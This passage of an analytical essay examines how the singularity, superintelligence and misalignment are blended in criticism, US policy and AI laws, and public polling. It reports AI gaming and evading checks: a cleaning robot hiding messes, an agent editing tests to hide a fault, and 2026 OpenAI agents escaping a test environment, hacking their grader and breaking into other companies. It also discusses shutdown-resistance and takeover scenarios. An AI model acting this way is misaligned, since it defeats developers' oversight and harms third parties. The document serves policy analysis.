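Some critics would say the ideas shouldn't be separated so neatly, because the same people have promoted them together for decades. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the name TESCREAL for this group of beliefs in 2023 and made their case in a 2024 journal paper. The name stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to common roots, including twentieth-century eugenics.

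Journalists had good historical grounds for merging the ideas. Thiel funded the institute that became MIRI, Kurzweil took part in its conference, and Bostrom co-founded a transhumanist association. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that both optimists like Kurzweil and those who worry about the risks, like Bostrom, expect rapid technological progress and sympathise with the idea of humanity surviving in another physical form. But Müller presents the argument that acceleration leads to a singularity separately from the argument that superintelligence creates risk, so a writer can describe the shared culture without merging the claims.

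In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan (2025) asks who benefits from talk of superintelligence. He argues that it turns questions about corporate accountability, job losses and biased algorithms into abstract puzzles, and makes the people who build AI look like humanity's indispensable guardians. This fits Altman and Musk, who have warned about AI while running AI companies, better than it fits Good, who wrote his 1998 warning in private notes. Swoboda and colleagues add that powerful industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the risks of their products. O'Sullivan also combines three separate claims when he describes superintelligence as a mind that surpasses people in every domain, can improve itself and may be hostile.

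Bareis and colleagues looked for the assumptions behind claims of existential risk in peer-reviewed papers. They searched two databases in September 2024, found 233 publications, and read 81 of them closely after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers. When authors brought up consciousness or awareness, they quickly moved from AI to AGI and the singularity, and tended to assume machines would acquire both traits. Almost none discussed the chips, investment and politics that AI development depends on.

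This is good evidence of blending in academic journals. It is weaker evidence about the best-known arguments, because the reviewers left out books and blogs, where Bostrom and Yudkowsky published much of their work, and because Bostrom's case does not require a conscious machine. Bareis and colleagues also merge opposing camps. The investor Marc Andreessen is one of the best-known opponents of what they call the "AI X-risk agenda". They describe him as a "tech accelerationist", yet write that he and Thiel helped to move that agenda into the centre of American policymaking.

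Other critics have used the blended story to dismiss the separate ideas in it. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho argues that machine learning advanced quickly because researchers shared data and code and competed on public challenges. He offers this as a better explanation than an "AI Singularity", which he links to "AI Doom" through Kurzweil and then Yudkowsky. His explanation may well be right about the pace of research, but it doesn't show what goals the resulting systems will pursue. He also describes alignment as the worry that AI will "be cruel to us", which again confuses misalignment with malice.

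Dejan Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, objects that software built for a fixed goal has no reason to make domination its "ultimate purpose". Bostrom agrees on that point, but he expects a machine to seek power as a means to its goal. Ruby Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, matches the stages of the AI story to those of religious prophecy, from a flawed world through tribulation to paradise, and concludes that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy". But the likeness is strongest when Kurzweil's paradise and Yudkowsky's catastrophe are treated as successive parts of one story, and neither man tells that story.

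Shared origins do not show that a claim is false. Graves made this point to Cegłowski by noting that religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, so people have to look at the results to learn which one works. Many people wrongly believed they could fly before the Wright brothers succeeded. Origins still matter when someone asks to be believed on trust. If a forecast relies on the judgement of people who share a movement and its funders, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers.

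### Loose terms on both sides

Swoboda and colleagues found that both critics and defenders use the main terms loosely. Joy Buolamwini, who criticises the focus on existential risk, moves between lethal weapons, fatal harm to individuals and structural violence without distinguishing them. Aidan Gomez, the head of an AI company, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. On the other side, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. The difference matters because a pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe without threatening human survival, and showing that extinction is unlikely does not show that such a pandemic is unlikely.

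Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential risk" mainly for human extinction. This definition makes claims easier to test, but it leaves out a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. They also write of "an intelligence explosion or technological singularity" as if the two were the same. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not a neutral assessment of the institute's critics.

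Swoboda and colleagues test three popular objections. The first is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. This could be true even if the ideas about the singularity, superintelligence and misalignment were all correct, because it is a claim about attention. Critics point to growing hype and investment, and funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. They find little evidence of distraction overall, but accept that there may be some trade-offs.

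The second objection is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, ignorant or malicious, so society should concentrate on those weaknesses. The reply is that this claim becomes trivial if every bad decision counts as human weakness, and that someone would still have to study how a disaster might happen in order to correct the relevant weaknesses.

The third argument is that people will have many chances to intervene. Pinker wrote that "the way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice a dangerous AI and turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that developers may not recognise a dangerous system before they build it, and that competition discourages them from stopping. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called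 for in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues expect that a superintelligence, once built, would copy itself, break into other systems and prepare for any attempt to shut it down.

That last answer depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence, since a machine that is better than people at nearly everything will also be better at avoiding shutdown. Schmidt's objection is much stronger when applied to weaker systems. People can switch off a coding agent that changes its own tests, as long as someone notices the change.

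## Policy: the 2016 White House report and the AI laws of 2025 and 2026

In October 2016 the White House published a report on artificial intelligence that treated the singularity, superintelligence and loss of human control as stages of a single scenario, and concluded that this scenario should have little effect on policy. By the end of 2025 California had a law about AI models that evade their developers' control, and its definitions don't mention superintelligence or a singularity.

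### Four paragraphs in the 2016 report

The National Science and Technology Council's Committee on Technology, a group of federal officials, wrote *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) after a series of workshops and a public request for comments. The report has four paragraphs on the long-term dangers of AI. In them, the committee described how an intelligent machine might design a better one, and so on, "leading in principle to an 'intelligence explosion' or 'singularity'". The committee used both terms for the same thing.

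The 2016 White House report then presented loss of control as "a dystopian vision of this process" that could leave people extinct. The committee traced this scenario to science fiction and to recent statements by influential industry leaders. It did not explain why the machines would act against people, so readers learned of the danger only as a bad outcome of the singularity.

The committee then contrasted this with "a more positive view", held by many researchers, of AI systems as helpers and teammates that people design to be safe. But people who worry about misalignment also want such systems, and doubt that anyone knows how to design very capable ones.

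In a more careful footnote, the committee wrote that explosive growth in intelligence may be neither likely nor possible, and that machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually after it passes the human level. The committee therefore knew that superintelligence does not require an explosion, but it did not ask whether people could control a superintelligence that arrived gradually.

The 2016 White House report concluded that long-term concerns about AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The report recommended dealing with existing security, privacy and safety problems and investing in research on longer-term capabilities.

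This is a better argument than calling the fears science fiction, but it depends on having plenty of time. The committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that AI that could match a person across the full range of cognitive tasks was at least decades away. But in a footnote it gave a range of expert estimates that started at 2030, only fourteen years later. A government that took 2030 seriously might have started to monitor large training runs or negotiate with other countries, measures that would have done little to protect privacy.

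### The cleaning robot

Twenty-five pages later, the committee discussed misalignment in a robot that cleans houses. It quoted five problems with such a robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). If the robot's makers reward it for an environment free of messes, it might switch off its vision, cover the messes up, or hide when people are around so that they can't tell it about new ones.

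Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was then at Google Brain. In June 2016, he and Ed Felten of the White House science office both spoke at a technical workshop on safety and control (Carnegie Mellon University, *Recorded Sessions*, 2016). Amodei's co-author Chris Olah had just announced their paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), where he wrote that most earlier discussion of AI safety had been "very hypothetical and speculative".

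The committee wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system without justified confidence that it is safe and controllable, and it recommended building up a field of AI safety engineering. It set aside misalignment only in machines more capable than people.

It also suggested that the overall problem could be described as how to give intelligent machines common sense. That description fits another of the paper's examples, a robot that pushes a wet mop into an electrical outlet because it doesn't know any better, but not the robot that hides from people, which needs some understanding of what people will do. More common sense would fix the first fault but might make the second worse. Officials who saw misalignment as a lack of common sense could expect it to fade as machines became more intelligent, and would have had little reason to connect the cleaning robot with superintelligence.

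### Why the committee set superintelligence aside

Some responses to the government's request for comments blended the ideas. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces a selection. A group within the Association for Computing Machinery dismissed "superintelligences" and the "technological singularity" together, as decades away and perhaps impossible. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, said that doomsday scenarios about a "runaway malevolent AI" belong in novels and school debating clubs.

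Other respondents had kept the ideas separate. Bostrom's institute proposed four research topics, none of which requires an intelligence explosion. They included how to stop algorithms from resisting interruption and from taking their objectives too literally. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence was sceptical about superintelligence but called research on safer AI urgent. It wrote that losing control of an AI system is no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. MIRI chose these excerpts because they concerned safety, so they don't show what most respondents thought, but they show that the officials had received the separate arguments.

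The committee based its decision on the long wait and the claim that the right policies were the same either way. Both reasons would have supported the same decision even if the report had never mentioned a singularity. Merging the ideas probably harmed the decision less than it harmed the committee's choice of questions. If loss of control can happen only in a distant intelligence explosion, there is no need to ask whether a robot that hides its messes would become more dangerous as it became more capable.

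MIRI called the report "very promising" because it recommended research on the longer term. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin was more critical. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016), he objected to a passage saying that many people compared AI's promise to advances in mobile computing. He thought the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons. He also suspected that officials had understated the impact to avoid alarming the public, but offered no evidence about their motives.

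### Obama's interview with Wired

President Barack Obama discussed the same subject with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, in an interview that *Wired* published online on 12 October 2016 (MIT News). He said that most people were worrying about whether a machine would take their job, not about the singularity (quoted by Robohub).

Obama distinguished specialized AI from generalized AI, but he described the latter through films. In the extract in Chorus.fm's *Barack Obama on AI, Medical Research, Self Driving Cars*, computers become smarter than people and "eventually conclude that we're not all that useful", then drug us or keep us in the Matrix. A machine that despises people is easy to dismiss as fiction, whereas his own officials' report described a cleaning robot that had no contempt for anyone.

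MIRI quotes him as saying it would be prudent to think about benchmarks that would show general intelligence developing. If it came in three or five decades, he said, our children or grandchildren would see it coming and work out what to do. This assumes gradual progress, but Bostrom had warned that AI might go from below human level to far above it with little notice. Benchmarks of general intelligence also measure a system's abilities rather than its goals.

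When Ito asked how to build society's values into AI, Obama talked about self-driving cars, which already existed (ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI*). Like the committee, he discussed the danger of superintelligence separately, as a matter for later generations.

### From extinction to superintelligence, 2023 to 2025

Governments and campaigners later based their warnings on different ideas. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), signed by researchers and public figures, said in one sentence that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't rely on the singularity, superintelligence or misalignment. It doesn't say how AI would cause extinction, so people who feared an engineered plague could sign it alongside people who feared a misaligned superintelligence.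 That helped the center show how many people were worried, but legislators can't write a rule until someone identifies the cause.

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. Misalignment is much more prominent in it than in the 2016 White House report. The declaration says that substantial risks may come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This concern covers highly capable general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the best of 2023, so it does not depend on human-level AI. The declaration cites the rapid and uncertain pace of change as a reason for urgency, but does not mention a singularity or superintelligence. It created no legal duties for developers.

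The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, by contrast, calls on governments to forbid the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. High capability is the reason for the ban, and evidence of control is one condition for lifting it. The ban doesn't depend on a feedback loop, so it would make sense even if engineers were approaching superintelligence slowly.

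The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. In the press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Stuart Russell said that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The actor Stephen Fry said in the press release that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he were right, nobody could meet the condition about control, and the ban would be permanent. Altman's later call for limits on superintelligence came close to Fry's view. Yoshua Bengio distinguished two sources of harm, asking scientists to work out how to design systems that cannot harm people "whether through misalignment or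 malicious use".

The institute also gave two definitions of superintelligence. On the statement's page, it would significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but in the press release the threshold is only "most". A machine that significantly outperformed everyone on 60% of tasks would be legal to develop under the first definition but not the second. Because the prohibition covers development, a regulator would have to judge how intelligent a system would be before anyone built it.

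### How the laws define the danger

California's legislators avoided that problem in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

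The incident must also be of a listed kind. A model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. The comparison with a human crime means a court need not decide whether a machine has intentions or is conscious, questions that had confused much of the press coverage.

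Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks, including the risk that a model they use internally evades their oversight. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for not following its own framework, but not simply because its model has the wrong goals.

In July 2026, agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment. SB 53 counts loss of control as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Whether that category would cover the break-out depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely found a way out.

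The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, used a similar mix of computing power and named harms. That version set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also counted a model's autonomous behavior "other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of such harm. This comes closer to misalignment, because it lets officials learn of a fault before it hurts anyone. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. From January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

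Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defined artificial superintelligence in a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Under their definition, an artificial superintelligence can work autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and could modify itself in ways that get around human control. This combines AGI, self-improvement and loss of control in one term. The definition could cover a machine that only matched people, but it would exclude one far more intelligent than any person if that machine could not modify itself.

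The senators' definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is much broader. It covers any case in which an AI system pursues goals different from those its designers or operators intended, so the agent that edits its tests to hide a billing fault would count. But the bill's main duty, to submit a system for federal evaluation before deployment, applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, because the senators needed a number that an official could check. That duty doesn't depend on either definition.

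| What triggers the rule | When an official can check it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | During training, from the developer's records | Dangerous models that need less computing power |
| Named harms | After an incident, or earlier through risk assessments | Misalignment that has not yet done serious damage |
| Level of intelligence | After testing a system, if people agree on the test | Misaligned systems of ordinary ability |

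Computing power is the easiest criterion to enforce, but it only roughly indicates a model's abilities and doesn't indicate its goals. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could match a model at the 10²⁶ threshold with an eighth of the operations, and the rule would not cover the new model. Named harms stay relevant as methods change. Legislators used both criteria so that officials would know which companies to watch and the companies would know what to look for.

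Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that federal AI legislation had largely stalled by late 2026, though Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress.

### When AI became "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 the White House made "superintelligence" harder to use as a legal term. President Trump issued an executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). He also signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord does not create legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary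 Super Intelligence Accord*).

The accord's practical measures could help with a misaligned system of any ability, so the name doesn't weaken them, but it causes confusion elsewhere. Someone who used "superintelligence" in its new official sense would read the 2025 statement as a demand to prohibit all AI, including spam filters. Anyone drafting a future law against superintelligence would first have to define the word differently from the way federal agencies use it.

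### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of the leading AI companies focused on speed in their open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026 and reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

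Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people signed. By one early count based on LinkedIn figures, the signers included 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, including DeepMind. The list is good evidence that senior researchers are worried, including several who lead their companies' research, but it is weaker evidence about the staff as a whole.

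The letter does not explain why the resulting systems might be dangerous, and its signatories gave different reasons when writing individually. Leo Gao of OpenAI feared an intelligence explosion, which he compared to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. A Google DeepMind researcher who signs as Xerxes worried about alignment, because researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but not "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". That problem would remain even if AI progress did not speed up.

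MIRI's Nate Soares objected to the letter's vagueness. He suspected readers would take "emerging risks" to mean existing models that break out of secure environments, while many signatories meant future machines that could replace humanity. He also doubted that the letter's "security measures" would help against a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", but defended it because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. That defense is reasonable, since the request makes sense under several such views. But the ambiguity will matter when governments choose their tools, because monitoring computing power might reveal a sudden acceleration, while finding a hidden goal would require tests of behavior.

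The break-out, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier, had made the request seem more urgent. OpenAI's agents had broken into a second company, Modal Labs, as well as Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

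### Amodei's two concerns

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that September, separated the arguments that the letter had combined. Amodei's first concern was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was the behavior of OpenAI's agents, which attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them.

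He then connected the two by saying that a swarm of agents with greater capabilities but "a similar level of *misalignment*" could have caused catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. This is his own estimate and could easily be wrong. If progress slowed, it would take longer for agents to become that capable, but they would still be just as misaligned.

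Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. In 2023, he thought, extra time would have been of little use, because studying alignment in the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he argued, the models were capable enough that researchers could learn from how they failed. By this argument, slowing down helps only if researchers spend the time on alignment.

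His proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) follow the same division. He wants legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The first three could expose a misaligned model even if AI never improved again. The speed limits would give evaluators more time to work. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic, which Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

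He is less careful about the word "exponential". In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that legislation moves far too slowly for AI. His evidence was that models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier, but by 2026 they wrote most of the code at the biggest AI companies. That is impressive progress, but two data points cannot show that it is exponential. His argument needs only the claim that AI is changing faster than Congress can pass laws.

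### David Sacks's objections

David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, opposed this kind of regulation. In September he said that developers were responsible for making their technology safe, and said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). OpenAI's agents plainly did not do what OpenAI intended, whether or not people are panicking. His claim about responsibility is more substantial, since developers know their own systems best. But Amodei, who runs one of those developers, had argued that commercial competition pushes them to take risks.

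On 30 November, after Amodei's second essay, Sacks criticized a proposed safety cutoff of 10²⁵ operations. He pointed out that leading models use about a hundred times as much computing power, roughly 10²⁷ operations, and said the cutoff could burden smaller developers and help richer laboratories (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Amodei's company would be among those best able to pay for the paperwork. The objection doesn't depend on any view about the singularity, superintelligence or misalignment, because a cutoff can be set too low even if the danger is real.

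Legislators could meet the objection by raising the cutoff or, as California did, by exempting developers with low revenue from the most expensive duties. Either change would give smaller developers more freedom but leave some capable models unexamined. The risk of leaving them unexamined depends on how much damage a misaligned model trained with 10²⁵ operations could do, which officials would have to determine by testing such models.

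## What surveys and experiments show about public understanding

Support for AI regulation is poor evidence of what a person thinks could go wrong, because people can support it without fearing that AI will kill them. When the research firm Engagious (2026) tested political messages on Americans, respondents backed six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included stronger export controls on AI chips and a compulsory "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

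Researchers have looked for better evidence by counting newspaper articles, asking people for their reasons and running experiments. None of these studies directly measured whether people blend the three concepts, but they give some idea of which dangers people have in mind.

### Hope and alarm in the newspapers

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) measured how The New York Times had written about AI over thirty years. Discussion of AI increased sharply after 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. At least in this newspaper, the alarming stories about Hawking and Musk appeared amid mostly hopeful coverage. Worries about losing control of AI had grown in the years before the study, but so had worries about ethics and jobs, and hopes for healthcare and education.

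Newer studies differ on the tone of news coverage of AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites one study that found coverage stressed the benefits of AI and played down the risks, and another that found headlines became more numerous and more negative after the release of ChatGPT. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a study of British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage often draws on existential risk.

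Counting articles by subject and mood can't show whether they blend the singularity, superintelligence and misalignment. An article about loss of control is counted the same way whether it describes a badly chosen goal or a machine that wakes up and rebels. To detect blending, someone would have to read each article and record the reason it gives for its conclusion, such as faster chips as evidence that machines will turn on people. Goode read films and news stories closely in a similar way, but he hand-picked his examples, so he could not say how common any pattern was.

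### Reasons for worrying

Many polls record that people fear AI but not why. In a King's College London poll of 2,000 people in the UK in April 2026, 41% agreed with the statement "I am afraid of AI". Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reported a British Science Association survey in which 36% of the British public thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. Those respondents might have been thinking of Skynet, autonomous weapons or something Hawking had said.

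For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the UK and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42% described computers doing something like thinking or learning, and 25% mentioned robots. Only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of them named *The Terminator*. This is only weak evidence that films made little difference, because people can pick up an idea from a film without naming it.

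The researchers then showed people eight short stories about what AI might do. The table gives four of them.

| What AI might do | Had heard this | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make people over-reliant on machines and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
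| Revolutionise medicine so that people could live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |

More than twice as many people had heard that computers might become more powerful than us as had heard that AI might let us live forever. The frightening part of the singularity story seems to have spread further in Britain than the hopeful part, even though Time's cover had promised immortality and Tim Urban had presented it as the alternative to extinction. Tabloid pictures of the Terminator may not be the main reason, because people with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard that computers might become more powerful than us (39%, against 47% of the rest). This surprised Cave and colleagues, given how much tabloids emphasise the idea.

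In June 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) and asked those who rated AI's risks as high to explain why in their own words. The most common reason, given by 27% of this group, was that people would lose abilities and connections with one another. Another 18% named false information, 17% loss of control, 11% malicious uses such as scams and hacking, and 9% lost jobs (summarised in New Space Economy, 2025).

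Even among the 17%, not everyone was describing a machine with the wrong goals. Pew Research Center quoted one man in that category who thought society would be too slow to regulate AI because the technology would "outpace our ability to anticipate outcomes". The category is broad enough to include both his worry about accelerating change and slow governments and the fear of a misaligned superintelligence.

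Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from late September, separated concern about misuse of AI from concern about loss of control. It found that 52% of American adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. It also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. At least 40% of adults were therefore concerned about survival but did not choose autonomous agents as the greater worry. Fear of extinction from AI is not the same as fear of losing control of it, and a headline about the 73% doesn't show which one people had in mind.

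### Questions that join the ideas

The wording of a poll question can merge separate ideas. In October 2025, Yahoo News and the polling firm YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely it was that AI would become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63% thought this at least somewhat likely. The question presents AI's advanced abilities as the reason humans would lose control. No answer fits the view of someone who expects people to lose control of fairly ordinary software because nobody checks it.

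Another poll mixed misuse with misalignment. The campaign group Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could be "used in ways that are dangerous", such as developing weapons of mass destruction or blackmailing users. A person would probably order the weapons, but the blackmail might come from a criminal using the AI or from the AI acting against its makers' wishes. The result doesn't show which example persuaded the 63% who said yes.

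The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) went furthest in merging the two ideas. It surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn, first giving them a description of "Superhuman AI" that included AI designing even better AI. The description added that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. Respondents therefore read about superintelligence and an intelligence explosion as a single thing before they judged its risks.

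Their judgements hardly varied from risk to risk. The share who called a risk a good reason not to develop such AI was 66% for extinction, 66% for systems becoming impossible to control, 65% for concentration of power and 64% for systems improving beyond human intervention. Among people who scored low on a quiz about what AI can already do, the shares for all six risks fell between 48% and 52%. These respondents may have been expressing a general unease or may have found every risk equally serious. Few respondents in the whole survey thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, so they did not simply accept the description.

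| Poll | What respondents read | What it joins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov, reported by SmarterArticles | AI becomes so advanced that people cannot control it | Ability and loss of control | 63% think it likely |
| Demand Progress | Weapons development or blackmail of users | Misuse and possible misalignment | 63% say yes |
| Future of Life Institute | AI beyond human level that designs better AI | Superintelligence and self-improvement | 61% to 66% for every risk |
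| YouGov, March 2026 | A technology ends the human race | AI and every other technology | 41% are concerned |

Asking people how "concerned" they are is also ambiguous, because the word covers both how likely something is and how bad it would be. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be very concerned. Hoes and Gilardi found a similar problem in their first experiment, which asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a harm. They realised that people might be rating either the harm's likelihood or its impact, so they asked about the two separately from then on.

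Pollsters have also repeated few questions for long enough to show a trend. Our World in Data names two recurring YouGov surveys among the exceptions. In one, YouGov asks workers whether they fear automation, and in the other, it asks whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. The second question is about robots, although a superintelligence would not need a body.

### Articles and videos that raise estimates

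The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of such risks, has tested whether news stories change people's minds. In April 2023 it recruited seven groups of 50 Americans and showed each group a different article or video about AI risk. Before and afterwards, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, estimated the chance that AI would do so, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

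Every item raised the average estimate. Yudkowsky's article in Time, which argued for shutting AI development down, raised it by 11 percentage points. Interviews on CNN and CNBC raised it by about 9 points, and a second Time article and a Fox News article by about 4. AI entered or moved up the list of three for 52% of people shown an Economist video or article, the highest share, and for about 30% of those shown either of the two Fox News items, the lowest.

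The Observatory suggested that people respond more to sources they trust. That may be right, but the items also differed in length, format, speaker and argument. With only 50 people in a group, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. No group read something unrelated, so some people may have raised their estimates merely because they guessed what the survey was about. The Observatory warned that it had measured only short-term effects.

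A test by AI Impacts with about 570 people came closer to comparing arguments. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, arguments for AI risk raised the average estimate of the risk of human extinction by 1.3% when presented without counterarguments. With counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. The answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, so small differences between polls deserve little weight.

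Much larger estimates come from people who chose to attend an event about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on surveys taken before and after a discussion at Harvard of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the discussion, the 89 people who completed both surveys gave a median estimate of 70% for extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development went on unimpeded. This self-selected audience is unlikely to resemble the general public.

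Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to hold people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction campaigns have not produced lasting public involvement, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. One obstacle they list is "exponential growth bias", people's tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. This bias would make an intelligence explosion hard to picture, but it should matter much less for misalignment, because people can see why an agent that fakes its test results is a problem without understanding exponential growth.

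### Do extinction stories crowd out other worries?

In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts complained that stories about superintelligence distract people from pressing issues. One thought that Bostrom's book had made superintelligence easy to talk about through vivid thought experiments, but that this did not make it the greatest risk.

Hoes and Gilardi tested this belief in three experiments in 2024, with a total of 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so they would sound alike.

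The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was not quite statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The much larger third experiment found no such effect. People in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

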